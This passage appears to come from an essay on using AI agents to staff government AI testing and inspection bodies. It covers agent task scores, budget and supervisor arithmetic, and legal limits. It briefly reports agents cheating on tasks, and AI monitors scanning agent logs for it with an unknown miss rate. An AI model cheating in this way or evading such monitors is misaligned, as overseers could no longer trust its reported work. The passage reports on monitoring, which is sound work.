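In a test by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent tried to answer a research question from a paper with authors at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Graders gave the agent's work 2 out of 6. Two of the institute's researchers helped to review the work and rejected it.

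AI looks more promising for reading records. Chen and colleagues used one AI system to search every agent's log for cheating and another to confirm what it found, because there was far too much for people to read. An inspectorate would face a similar task. However, nobody knows how many cases Chen and colleagues' search missed.

At $4 an hour, the $10 million that Congress set aside for the American testing body in 2024 would buy 2.5 million hours of work by AI agents, or about 1,250 full-time years, if none of the money went to experiments. But if one person could supervise ten agents, the body would need 125 supervisors, roughly as many technical staff as the British institute has. It would also be inspecting companies with agents bought from those same companies.

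AI can't supply legal authority either. The American officer who checks exports across all of Southeast Asia and Australia could have an AI system go through shipping records overnight, but would still need permission to open a warehouse.
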